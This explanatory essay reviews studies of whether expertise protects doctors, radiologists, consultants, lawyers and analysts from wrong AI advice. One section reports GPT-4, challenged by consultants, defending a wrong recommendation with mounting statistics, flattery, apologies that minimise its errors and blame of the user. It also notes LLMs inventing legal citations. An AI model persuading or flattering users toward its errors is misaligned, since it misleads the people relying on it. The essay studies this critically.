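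Dermatologists judging melanomas would be a better test, since they are right often enough that bad advice could make them less accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also explained them. These averages combine right and wrong predictions, so the explanations might have helped dermatologists spot the AI's mistakes, or might just have made its right answers more convincing, as they did for lay people. Explanations may persuade specialists too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained itself.

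### What the deference measure picks up

Xu and colleagues say that the lay and physician experiments are not directly comparable, so they recruited students to do the same task as the physicians. But the comparison between physicians and students depends on the study's measure of deference, which has a separate problem.

A physician counts as deferential if she gets every AI-wrong case wrong, whether or not she followed the AI. There were only two or three such cases per person. Imagine physicians who ignore the AI completely and are right 11.5% of the time. The chance of missing all of 2.5 cases is

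0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74

so about 74% of them would count as deferential without having deferred to anything. If students were right 8% of the time, 81% of them would count as deferential on the same basis. That is a gap of about 7 points, as large as the one the researchers found, and it comes entirely from the physicians being slightly better at recognising skin diseases.

A small difference in skill could produce the result even if the AI influenced neither group, though this doesn't show that the students resisted the AI as well as the physicians did. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 13.0 points.

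The measure works better for lay people. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has only about a 9% chance of misjudging both photographs that the AI got wrong, so a lay person who misjudged both had quite likely been misled.

Even so, the definition of deference accounts for part of a finding that Zewe repeats, that the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most. Deferential lay people scored 65.8% unaided, compared with 72.5% for the rest. People avoided the label by getting right at least one photograph that the AI got wrong, and those photographs also counted towards their unaided score. One extra right answer out of 12 is worth 8.3 points, more than the 6.7-point difference between the groups. Weaker performers may well defer more, and it would make sense for them to do so.

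### Seeing the explanation first

Physicians' resistance was weaker when the AI's answer came first, according to Columbia DBMI. Among those who saw LLM explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher in that order. If this is right, expertise protects doctors mainly when they make up their own minds before reading the AI's argument.

However, the 153 physicians were split across four forms of advice and two orders, leaving about 19 in each combination, so a difference of 19 points is three or four people. After adjustment, the estimate shrinks to 12 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 29 points higher. For physicians who saw only the prediction, the order made almost no difference. Lay people were also more often deferential when the AI came first, by 8.4 points on average, but this too could be chance.

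The order also had no clear effect on final accuracy in either group. Physicians were 2 points less accurate in the human-first order. Since the AI was usually right, any extra deference to its mistakes could have been offset by extra deference to its correct answers. The order effect justifies a larger experiment, but it's too uncertain to show that physicians lose their protection when the AI goes first.

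### Which comparison holds up best

The comparison between physicians and medical students is the most useful of those that involve expertise. Both groups saw the same diseases, with the same AI and the same kinds of explanation, so differences in the task can't explain the result. The result modestly supports the idea that clinical experience helps people get the right answer when an AI is wrong. It doesn't establish that experience helps them resist a persuasive explanation, because the physicians may just have started with more right answers.

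The study's most reliable result, which covers only lay people, is that they followed the AI more when it gave a few written reasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to different forms of advice on the same task, and chose a task that people got right often enough for wrong advice to noticeably lower their accuracy. A comparable experiment with doctors would need easier cases, many more wrong predictions and a record of how often doctors adopt the AI's wrong answer.

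All of this evidence comes from explanations by GPT-4V, a 2023 model that wrote each one in a single attempt and couldn't answer questions about it. Xu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to more advanced models. A better model might detect that a diagnosis was wrong and refuse to justify it, which would help both doctors and patients. But if it did justify the diagnosis, it could cite features that are rare in harmless moles instead of merely listing asymmetry, and a doctor's experience would then give her less reason to object.

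## How much does wrong AI advice lower doctors' accuracy, and does experience help?

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology study were seldom right without help, so wrong AI advice could not lower their accuracy much. Several other experiments have measured how wrong advice changes the accuracy of doctors who are usually right on their own.

One of the most direct tests with an LLM took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wanted to, recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half of the doctors got GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged.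 For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three other doctors, who did not know who was in which group, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The mean score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

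These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were still right. If both groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on the other three, some 23 points lower. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service from the journal's publisher. If the rest were unaffected, scores fell by over 30 points among those who did. By the same arithmetic, doctors still gave the right top diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, so the errors did not mislead them most of the time.

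The trial is too small to show much about whether experience helps. Splitting each group of 22 into senior and junior doctors would leave about 11 of each, so only a very large difference would be detectable. Because every doctor took the 20-hour course, the trial also can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't make them immune to wrong AI advice.

### The missing group without AI

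The gap between the two groups may come from right advice raising the first group's scores, wrong advice lowering the second group's, or both. Without a group that got no advice, we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

If the doctors would have scored 74% without AI advice, as doctors did on different cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues, then right advice raised their score by about 11 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 12. Advice that was wrong half the time would then have left their average score about the same. But if they would have scored 85% without advice, the whole gap between their scores with right and wrong advice would be harm from the wrong advice.

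In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A wrong diagnosis from a textbook or a colleague may also mislead a doctor. To show that errors mislead doctors more when they come from AI, the researchers would have had to give some doctors the same errors from a human source.

This objection is fair if automation bias means a special trust in machines. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues did vary the supposed source, and wrong advice misled doctors about as often under either label. But in the usual, looser sense, the doctors in Pakistan evidently showed automation bias, whether or not they would have followed the same wrong advice from a textbook.

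The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. A course on the weaknesses of AI should help if doctors are misled because they trust machines too much, but it should help less if any plausible mistake would mislead them as much. The trained doctors' results fit the second explanation, but the evidence is weak because there was no untrained group for comparison. In 2026, Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues tested another possible remedy, a warning signal, on 72 AI-trained doctors using ChatGPT-5.1.

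### A measured loss

An earlier experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in December 2023, did record how clinicians performed without AI advice. In the survey, clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

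According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. Accuracy rose to 75.9% when they saw an ordinary image model's predictions, and to 77.4% when the model also explained them. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell to 61.7%.

The 11-point loss looks much larger than the 3-point gain partly because the clinicians, like the lay people in Xu and colleagues' study, started with more right answers than wrong ones. They lost a net 15% or so of their right answers with the biased model and corrected a net 11% or so of their wrong ones with the ordinary model.

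Regulators had called for AI models to provide explanations so that users could catch errors. In this study, explanations barely helped. They raised clinicians' accuracy with the biased model by 2.2 points, to 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many would not have known what to look for. Their median age was 34, so the average result is weak evidence of how doctors with decades of practice would do.

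### Three levels of experience reading mammograms

Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that clinicians with AI support diagnosed skin cancer more accurately than clinicians or AI alone, according to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. The least experienced clinicians gained the most, as *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes. They might plausibly also lose the most from bad advice.

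Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images that guides what doctors do next. With each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

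The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. Wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy in every group, but least among the very experienced, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

Since nobody read these mammograms without suggestions, the drop again mixes the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. A simple model gives a rough idea of each. Suppose that a radiologist either copies the suggestion or relies on her own reading, and copies right and wrong suggestions equally often. When the suggestion is wrong, she can be right only if she doesn't copy it. Then

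share copied = accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice

accuracy alone = accuracy with wrong advice / (1 − share copied)

For the inexperienced group, the share copied comes to about 60% and accuracy alone to 0.198 / 0.401, or 49%.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Correct alone (rough estimate) | Correct over all 40 with advice (calculated) |
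|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% | 71% |

On these estimates, the very experienced radiologists copied only 37% of suggestions, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 27 points compared with reading alone. The drop for inexperienced radiologists was similar, at 30 points, because the very experienced deferred less often but were more likely to be giving up a right answer when they did.

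The estimates hold only if radiologists could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If a group could, its accuracy without AI would have been lower than the table shows, and the harm from wrong advice would have been smaller. Experienced radiologists may well have been better at telling them apart, in which case experience protected them more than the estimates imply. Even the reported 45.5% is uncertain, because the most experienced group had only five people.

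Inexperienced radiologists had good reason to defer to the supposed AI, which was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%). Alone, they would have been right on 49%. Using it raised their overall accuracy by about 12 points (last column), even with the mistakes it caused. The very experienced group gained nothing, because they were already about as accurate as the AI.

Experience made a clearer difference when the AI gave a false alarm by suggesting a higher category than the correct one. On the researchers' measure of bias towards the AI's suggestion, inexperienced doctors scored 4.0, moderately experienced doctors 2.4 and very experienced doctors 1.2.

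### False alarms and missed cancers

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software that detects aneurysms and once without it. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

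The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For the three moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for the three very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

This study gives stronger evidence than the mammogram study that experience helps. All three groups started with almost the same accuracy, so the juniors' larger drop can't be explained by a higher starting point. The readers also saw the AI's marks before the original images, which may make people more likely to defer to the AI. The very experienced readers still resisted the wrong advice, though there were only three of them.

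The juniors also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. The more experienced readers found nearly all of them without help.

Disbelieving the AI may not be enough to prevent harm. Two of the radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to order a follow-up examination for anything the software marked, even if they doubted it. The very experienced group did not order more follow-ups in the experiment, where they faced no legal risk.

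When an AI raises a false alarm, an expert can inspect the marked spot and see that it is only a loop in a blood vessel, but when the AI misses something, there is no mark to inspect. In a study by Yan Chen and colleagues that *Radiology* published in July 2026, ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. On the 14 cases in which the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

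The AI's false alarms did not lower readers' accuracy as its missed cancers did. On the 14 cases where the AI marked a cancer that wasn't there, readers correctly cleared more of the patients with the AI than without it (39% against 21%). Eye tracking results may partly explain why readers missed cancers. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers looked at slightly fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47) and spent slightly less time on each, but the differences were small.

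Long experience seems to protect doctors against false reports of aneurysms, but it may not protect them when the software misses a finding. In a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, those with more experience made more errors of omission, meaning they failed to notice problems the automation didn't flag. An expert who relies on the software to direct her attention may never look closely at the place where her knowledge would have helped.

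### Trainees with wrong estimates from an LLM

The sharpest difference by training comes from a study of radiology residents. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI LLM, to write 15 fictional breast cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case described the imaging findings in words and included an AI estimate of cancer risk, with a statement interpreting it. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each of the 20 residents saw only one version of each case.

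The ten residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was suitable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For the ten residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. When the patient had cancer and the AI underestimated the risk, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

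The senior residents also noticed that something was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the estimates was 5 when the estimate was suitable and 1 when it was not, while the juniors' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. The seniors trusted the suitable estimates more than the juniors did, so their resistance was selective and not just a low opinion of AI.

Residents with four or five years of training were almost immune to wrong advice, while radiologists with 15 years of experience were not, probably because their tasks differed. The case gave the residents the scan findings, so they didn't have to interpret an image, and anyone who knew what those findings meant could see that an estimate 40 points off contradicted them. The radiologists in the mammogram study had to judge the image themselves, and a suggested category could influence what they thought they saw.

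We also can't attribute the whole difference to resisting AI, because the juniors were worse at the task even with good advice. When the patient had cancer and the estimate was suitable, they still chose the right group of BI-RADS categories only 44% of the time. If they couldn't classify a case themselves, they had little basis for rejecting a wrong classification.

An exploratory comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) points in the same direction. Compared with working alone, working with an AI lowered accuracy by 18 points among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, and by 10 points among physicians, who train for longer. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Having the AI withhold some of its predictions recovered 13 points for the advanced practice providers but only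 2 for the physicians, which left the physicians further below their baseline than the advanced practice providers.

### Specialists with wrong answers from an LLM

Specialists are harder to study because they often gain little from the AI. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave five cases of rare blood diseases to 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of seniority. The doctors diagnosed each case three times: alone, after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 (an early reasoning model from OpenAI), and after reading the model's reasoning. The two groups outside haematology improved significantly, but the two groups of haematologists, who had started well ahead, did not.

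Yu and colleagues report that doctors were much less likely to improve when the right disease was missing from the AI's list, and that reading the reasoning did not change this. They take this as a sign that wrong lists mislead doctors, but their analysis combined doctors whose answers got worse with doctors whose answers stayed the same. A haematologist who sensibly ignored ten wrong suggestions would count the same as one who abandoned a correct diagnosis. The result shows only that doctors rarely benefit from a list without the right answer, as one would expect.

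Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted how often physicians abandoned their own answers after seeing an AI's. They recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of practice after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from a system built on Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. The system also cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the system's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

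The specialists' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. They switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The difference between these rates, about 29 points, suggests they could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. It was only 1.5 to 8 points among the lay people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues.

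Almost all of those losses came when a citation seemed to support the AI's answer. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported a wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. No passage could really have supported a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that many were about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settled the question.

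This is closer to being persuaded by an argument than anything in the imaging studies, because the physicians examined the AI's evidence and misjudged it rather than simply trusting its answer. But they rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the passage generously. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and the comparison rests on only 48 decisions, which is also too few to show whether physicians with ten years of practice resisted wrong advice better than those with two.

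Wrong AI advice can do more harm than right advice does good, even when experts rarely follow the AI. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. They moved to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a right answer in 38.

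The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). Like the cadets' 3.9% in the aircraft experiment, this is a share of all assessments, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned correct answers, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

### Where experience helps

Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI advice on some tasks but does not reliably eliminate it. It came closest to eliminating the harm for false aneurysm alarms and written breast cases, where a trained doctor could check the AI's claim against the material in front of her. When the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists did better than juniors but still got more than half of the cases wrong. In the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, years of experience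 did not reliably predict who would follow wrong advice.

The evidence is thinnest for the errors most relevant to this question, those in which an LLM supports a wrong diagnosis with reasons or citations. No experiment here compares how senior and junior specialists respond to such errors, and the groups of very experienced readers in the imaging studies had three and five members. Years in practice may also be the wrong thing to measure. A fifth-year resident who has just finished a breast rotation may be more likely to catch a mistake about a breast lesion than a physician with 20 years in another field.

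## What happens when analysts and other professionals check a confident AI?

Management consultants usually work from spreadsheets and interviews, and a wrong recommendation based on them can look as sound as a right one. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which hires only about 1% of its applicants, a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They report the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), which first appeared as a working paper in September 2023.

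The 373 consultants who worked on the case had to tell the head of a hypothetical company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would draw the wrong conclusion even with the interview notes.

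The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

| Group | Consultants | Right brand | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and guidance | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

With access to GPT-4, the consultants gave 16% fewer right answers than they would have alone, or 29% fewer if they also got the guidance. They had good reason to try hard, since BCG uses cases like this one in job interviews, and supervisors heard about the top 20% of performers, which could affect bonuses. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the guidance helped. The 20-hour course that the doctors in Pakistan took didn't fully protect them from wrong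 advice either.

The experiment had no lay group, so it can't show whether consultants resist a wrong LLM better than other people. Consultants who had been at the firm for less time were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, and those who had solved a similar case beforehand were about 11 points more likely to. But these figures combine all three groups, including the one without AI, so they show that experienced and skilled consultants did better on the case, not whether GPT-4 misled them less.

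Studies of skill in other fields have had mixed results. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, Choi and Schwarcz (2024) found that AI help greatly improved the law exams of the weakest students but made the strongest students do worse. Otis and colleagues found the reverse among small-business owners in Kenya, where high performers gained from AI advice and low performers tended to do worse when they followed it. The strong law students' decline doesn't mean they were more gullible, because they had more right answers to lose. The better business owners may have gained because they chose more wisely which advice to act on.

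Because the researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, their figures measure the harm from a wrong answer, not how often GPT-4 was wrong. On 18 product-development tasks that suited the model, graders scored consultants who used it about 32% higher than those who didn't. Newer models may solve cases that GPT-4 got wrong, so professionals have to keep relearning which answers need checking.

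### Wrong answers with better arguments

The last column of the table is a warning for anyone who reviews such work. The graders were business students and BCG consultants from outside the experiment. They did not know which brand was right and rated only how clear, persuasive and coherent each argument was.

Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on the quality of their arguments than those without it, after adjustment. Their scores were roughly 7 out of 10, compared with an average of 6.0 for consultants who chose the right brand without AI. A manager who judged recommendations by how well they were argued would therefore tend to prefer the wrong ones that GPT-4 had helped to write.

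### What happened when consultants pushed back

A consultant using GPT-4 could go wrong in two ways. She could pass on its recommendation without comparing it with the interviews, or she could read the interviews, notice that something didn't fit, and accept the recommendation anyway. The first problem calls for time, habits or rules that make people check. The second is harder to remedy, because the person checked and still didn't recognize the AI's mistake.

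The shorter working times suggest that some consultants skipped the check, but they may just have saved time on typing by having GPT-4 write the text. The chat logs give a closer view, and Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues analysed them in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh describes that paper for MIT's business school in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

Consultants challenged GPT-4 by asking it to justify its answer, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing. At first, its replies added statistics and analysis to support the same recommendation. If a consultant kept objecting, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. GPT-4's apologies presented its errors as minor, and one reply blamed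 the user for not providing any financial data.

Published accounts differ on the number of consultants. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. The two GPT-4 groups in the table add up to 244, so the 72 were probably the ones who challenged the model in the chat. The prompts probably came from all 244, at about 18 each, because 72 people would have had to send about 60 each in half an hour.

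About 70% of the consultants may never have challenged GPT-4 in the chat. Skills4Good AI's newsletter *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's output, which would be only 3% of the prompts.

Some of the 70% of consultants who didn't challenge GPT-4 probably checked its recommendation anyway. Of the 244 consultants, 159 chose the right brand and only 72 challenged the model, so at least 87 chose correctly without challenging it. GPT-4 may have given a few of them the right answer, but many probably read the interviews, saw that the recommendation was wrong and didn't bother to argue.

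### Did the replies change anyone's mind?

Walsh quotes Randazzo as saying that the human "is persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the answer. Chat logs don't show which of these happened, because they record what people typed but not what they believed. A consultant who stopped arguing may have changed her mind, run out of patience, or decided to ignore GPT-4 and recommend the other brand. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* makes the suitably cautious claim that the flood of material could convince users to override their expert judgment.

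To measure persuasion, we would need to know which brand each consultant chose before and after the exchange, and to compare these consultants with others whose challenges got short, neutral replies. The BCG experiment randomised access to GPT-4 and the guidance, but not the style of GPT-4's replies, so we can't tell whether the apologies and statistics made any difference. The consultants who pushed hardest may also have been the most doubtful from the start and the hardest to convince.

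Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a single right answer, in which case GPT-4 was just defending a reasonable position. The first point is fair, since current models may respond differently to a challenge. The second is less convincing, because 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the answer the case's designers intended, and they wouldn't have agreed so often if the choice were a matter of taste.

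If GPT-4 had been right about the brand, the consultants would have wanted it to defend its answer. But if it would have defended a wrong answer in the same way, its replies were no better as evidence than GPT-4V's explanations of moles. A model that changed its answer after every objection would be just as uninformative. Either way, a consultant has to go back to the interviews, and her expertise helps because she knows what to look for.

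### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have skipped checks that require little expertise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a Reuters report of lawyers in New York who submitted briefs citing six fictitious cases. LLMs can produce such citations because they generate plausible text, so a made-up case can have a realistic name, court and date.

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by searching a legal database. If the New York lawyers had searched for the six cases, they would have found none of them. They were trained in law, and a law student could have done the check, so their mistake almost certainly wasn't due to a lack of knowledge. Asking the chatbot whether its citations are real would not count as a check, for the same reason that arguing with GPT-4 didn't settle which brand was best.

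A check would fail if, for example, the AI cited a real case and claimed that it supported the client, and the lawyer read the judgment and wrongly agreed. Dermatology physicians made a similar mistake in the study by Chanda and colleagues, often judging that a real passage supported a wrong answer. In court, this mistake is harder to spot than an invented case, because opposing lawyers will find the case when they look it up and then have to argue about what it means.

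Counts of court filings with invented citations are a poor measure of how well lawyers resist wrong AI arguments. They include only the filings in which somebody noticed the problem, and an invented case is much easier to notice than a misread one. They also leave out the invented citations that lawyers caught before filing. The count could rise because lawyers have become less careful, because more of them use AI, or because judges and opponents have started looking.

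A careful lawyer could understandably get into the habit of skipping citation checks. Suppose an LLM invents 1 citation in 100, a brief has 20 citations, and each takes two minutes to look up. Checking would take her 40 minutes per brief, and she would find nothing wrong in about four briefs out of five. But if she stopped checking, about 18% of her briefs would contain at least one invented case. A better model that invented 1 citation in 1,000 would still put one in about 2% of her briefs, and the 40 minutes would feel even more wasteful.

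None of the experiments here gave practising lawyers, auditors or financial analysts a wrong AI argument to assess. The court filings are evidence about whether professionals check, but offer little evidence of how well those professionals would judge a wrong legal or financial argument if they read it carefully.

### How overconfidence affects checking

Intelligence analysts often can't look up whether an AI is right. If an AI predicts that two countries will sign a ceasefire by the end of the year, an analyst has to compare its reasoning with her own judgement, so it matters whether she knows how reliable that judgement is.

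*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) suggests that many national security officials are overconfident in their own judgement. The study surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them attending advanced military colleges, from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgements about how likely statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Their careers don't seem to have made them less overconfident, because 775 people recruited online did about as badly on one version of the survey.

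The officials did not receive any AI advice, but a calculation shows how overconfidence like theirs could lead someone to reject good advice. Suppose an official is 90% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and an AI disagrees with her. The AI is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she really were right 90% of the time, she should keep her answer. But if she is right only 57% of the time, the AI is right in 75% of such disagreements, so she should accept its answer.

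Suppose the AI agrees with her. She would put the chance that both are wrong at only about 3%, so checking hardly seems worthwhile. The real chance is about 16%. The same overconfidence that makes her reject good advice when the AI contradicts her also makes her leave bad advice unchecked when it agrees with her. If she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as might happen if both learned from similar reports, the real chance is higher than 16%.

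The officials were also more overconfident about statements they believed than about statements they doubted. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, an error of 33 points, while those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points. If this carries over to an AI's claims, officials would be more prone to accept false ones than to reject true ones. That would be the opposite of what Logg and colleagues found about national security professionals, who discounted advice heavily, though the two studies measured different things.

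Quick survey answers may also be a poor guide to careful work. The study cites an analysis by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Analysts like these would instead risk giving up a right answer too easily when an AI disagreed.

Two minutes of training made the surveyed officials significantly less overconfident. The survey did not test whether it would also make them better at using AI advice.

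### Professionals who misjudged their own reliance

Hood (2023) studied AI advice directly in *The Devil You Don't Know*. He ran his experiments during a 2020–21 fellowship at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so we can learn little from them about fluent arguments from an LLM.

Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations came with more explanation. They also said they relied on these recommendations more, but their decisions showed that they did not. If they accepted about as many recommendations as before, they may have become better at choosing which ones to accept, which would be selective resistance. The explanations may instead have helped them work out the answers themselves.

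The professionals were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. So the content of the explanations can't be the only reason they improved. Choosing may make people pay more attention to what they get, and Hood found that it made the professionals more engaged in the task.

The gap between reported and actual reliance is a problem for organisations that count on expert review. If a manager asks her analysts how much they depend on the AI, their answers may be wrong even if they are honest. She would learn more by comparing their work with and without it. Self-rated expertise, which some of Hood's work used, has the same problem, because people who are overconfident about facts may well overrate their expertise too.

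### What it costs to check a claim

The time and money needed to check an AI's claim vary between professions and between claims within one profession. The times in this table are rough estimates, except the consultants' time, which comes from the BCG experiment.

| Professional | The AI's claim | What would expose a mistake | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | This case exists | A database search | Minutes |
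| Lawyer | This case supports your client | Reading the judgment and later cases | Hours |
| Radiologist | There is an aneurysm at this spot | A close look at the spot | Minutes or less |
| Radiologist | There is no cancer on this mammogram | A full reading of the images | As long as working without AI |
| Consultant | This brand has the most potential | Comparing the interviews with the spreadsheet | Up to 38 minutes, the average for the whole case without AI |
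| Intelligence analyst | These countries will sign a ceasefire | Waiting to see what happens | Months |

When a check takes minutes, whether someone does it matters more than how expert they are. A programmer who can run code to see if it works is in a similar position, at least for errors a test would reveal. Expertise matters more when a check takes hours, because the professional has to decide which parts of the argument to spend time on. The very experienced radiologists who dismissed false aneurysm marks could check them quickly and had the skill to do it well.

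Consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner on average than those without it, but checking all the interviews and figures again would probably have taken up most or all of the time saved. Rereading only the interviews would have been quicker, but a consultant would have had to suspect that the mistake was there.

Professionals also find it harder to learn from their mistakes when an AI's answer takes a long time to check. A lawyer who searches for a citation knows within minutes whether the AI invented it. An analyst who accepts a wrong forecast may have changed jobs before events disprove it, and may never find out about her mistake.

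## Why might knowledge make people harder to persuade, or easier?

In 1968, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that knowledge could make people either harder or easier to persuade, because a message has to be received and then accepted before it can change someone's mind. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on the same two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

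Receiving a message means both coming across it and understanding it. People who know a lot about politics follow the news, so they receive more messages. But they are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their views, so they accept fewer of those they receive. The chance that someone changes their mind is therefore

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt)

The numbers in this example are invented. The last column gives the results if an experiment showed everyone the message, raising the chance of receiving it to 0.95 for all three groups.

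| Political knowledge | Receives | Accepts, if received | Changes opinion | Changes opinion in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

In everyday life, moderately informed people change their minds most. The least informed seem slightly harder to persuade than the best informed, but only because most of them never receive the message. In the experiment, the least informed are the easiest to persuade, and the chance of changing one's mind falls steadily as knowledge increases. So even if knowledgeable people resist an argument better than others in a laboratory, they may not in a real campaign.

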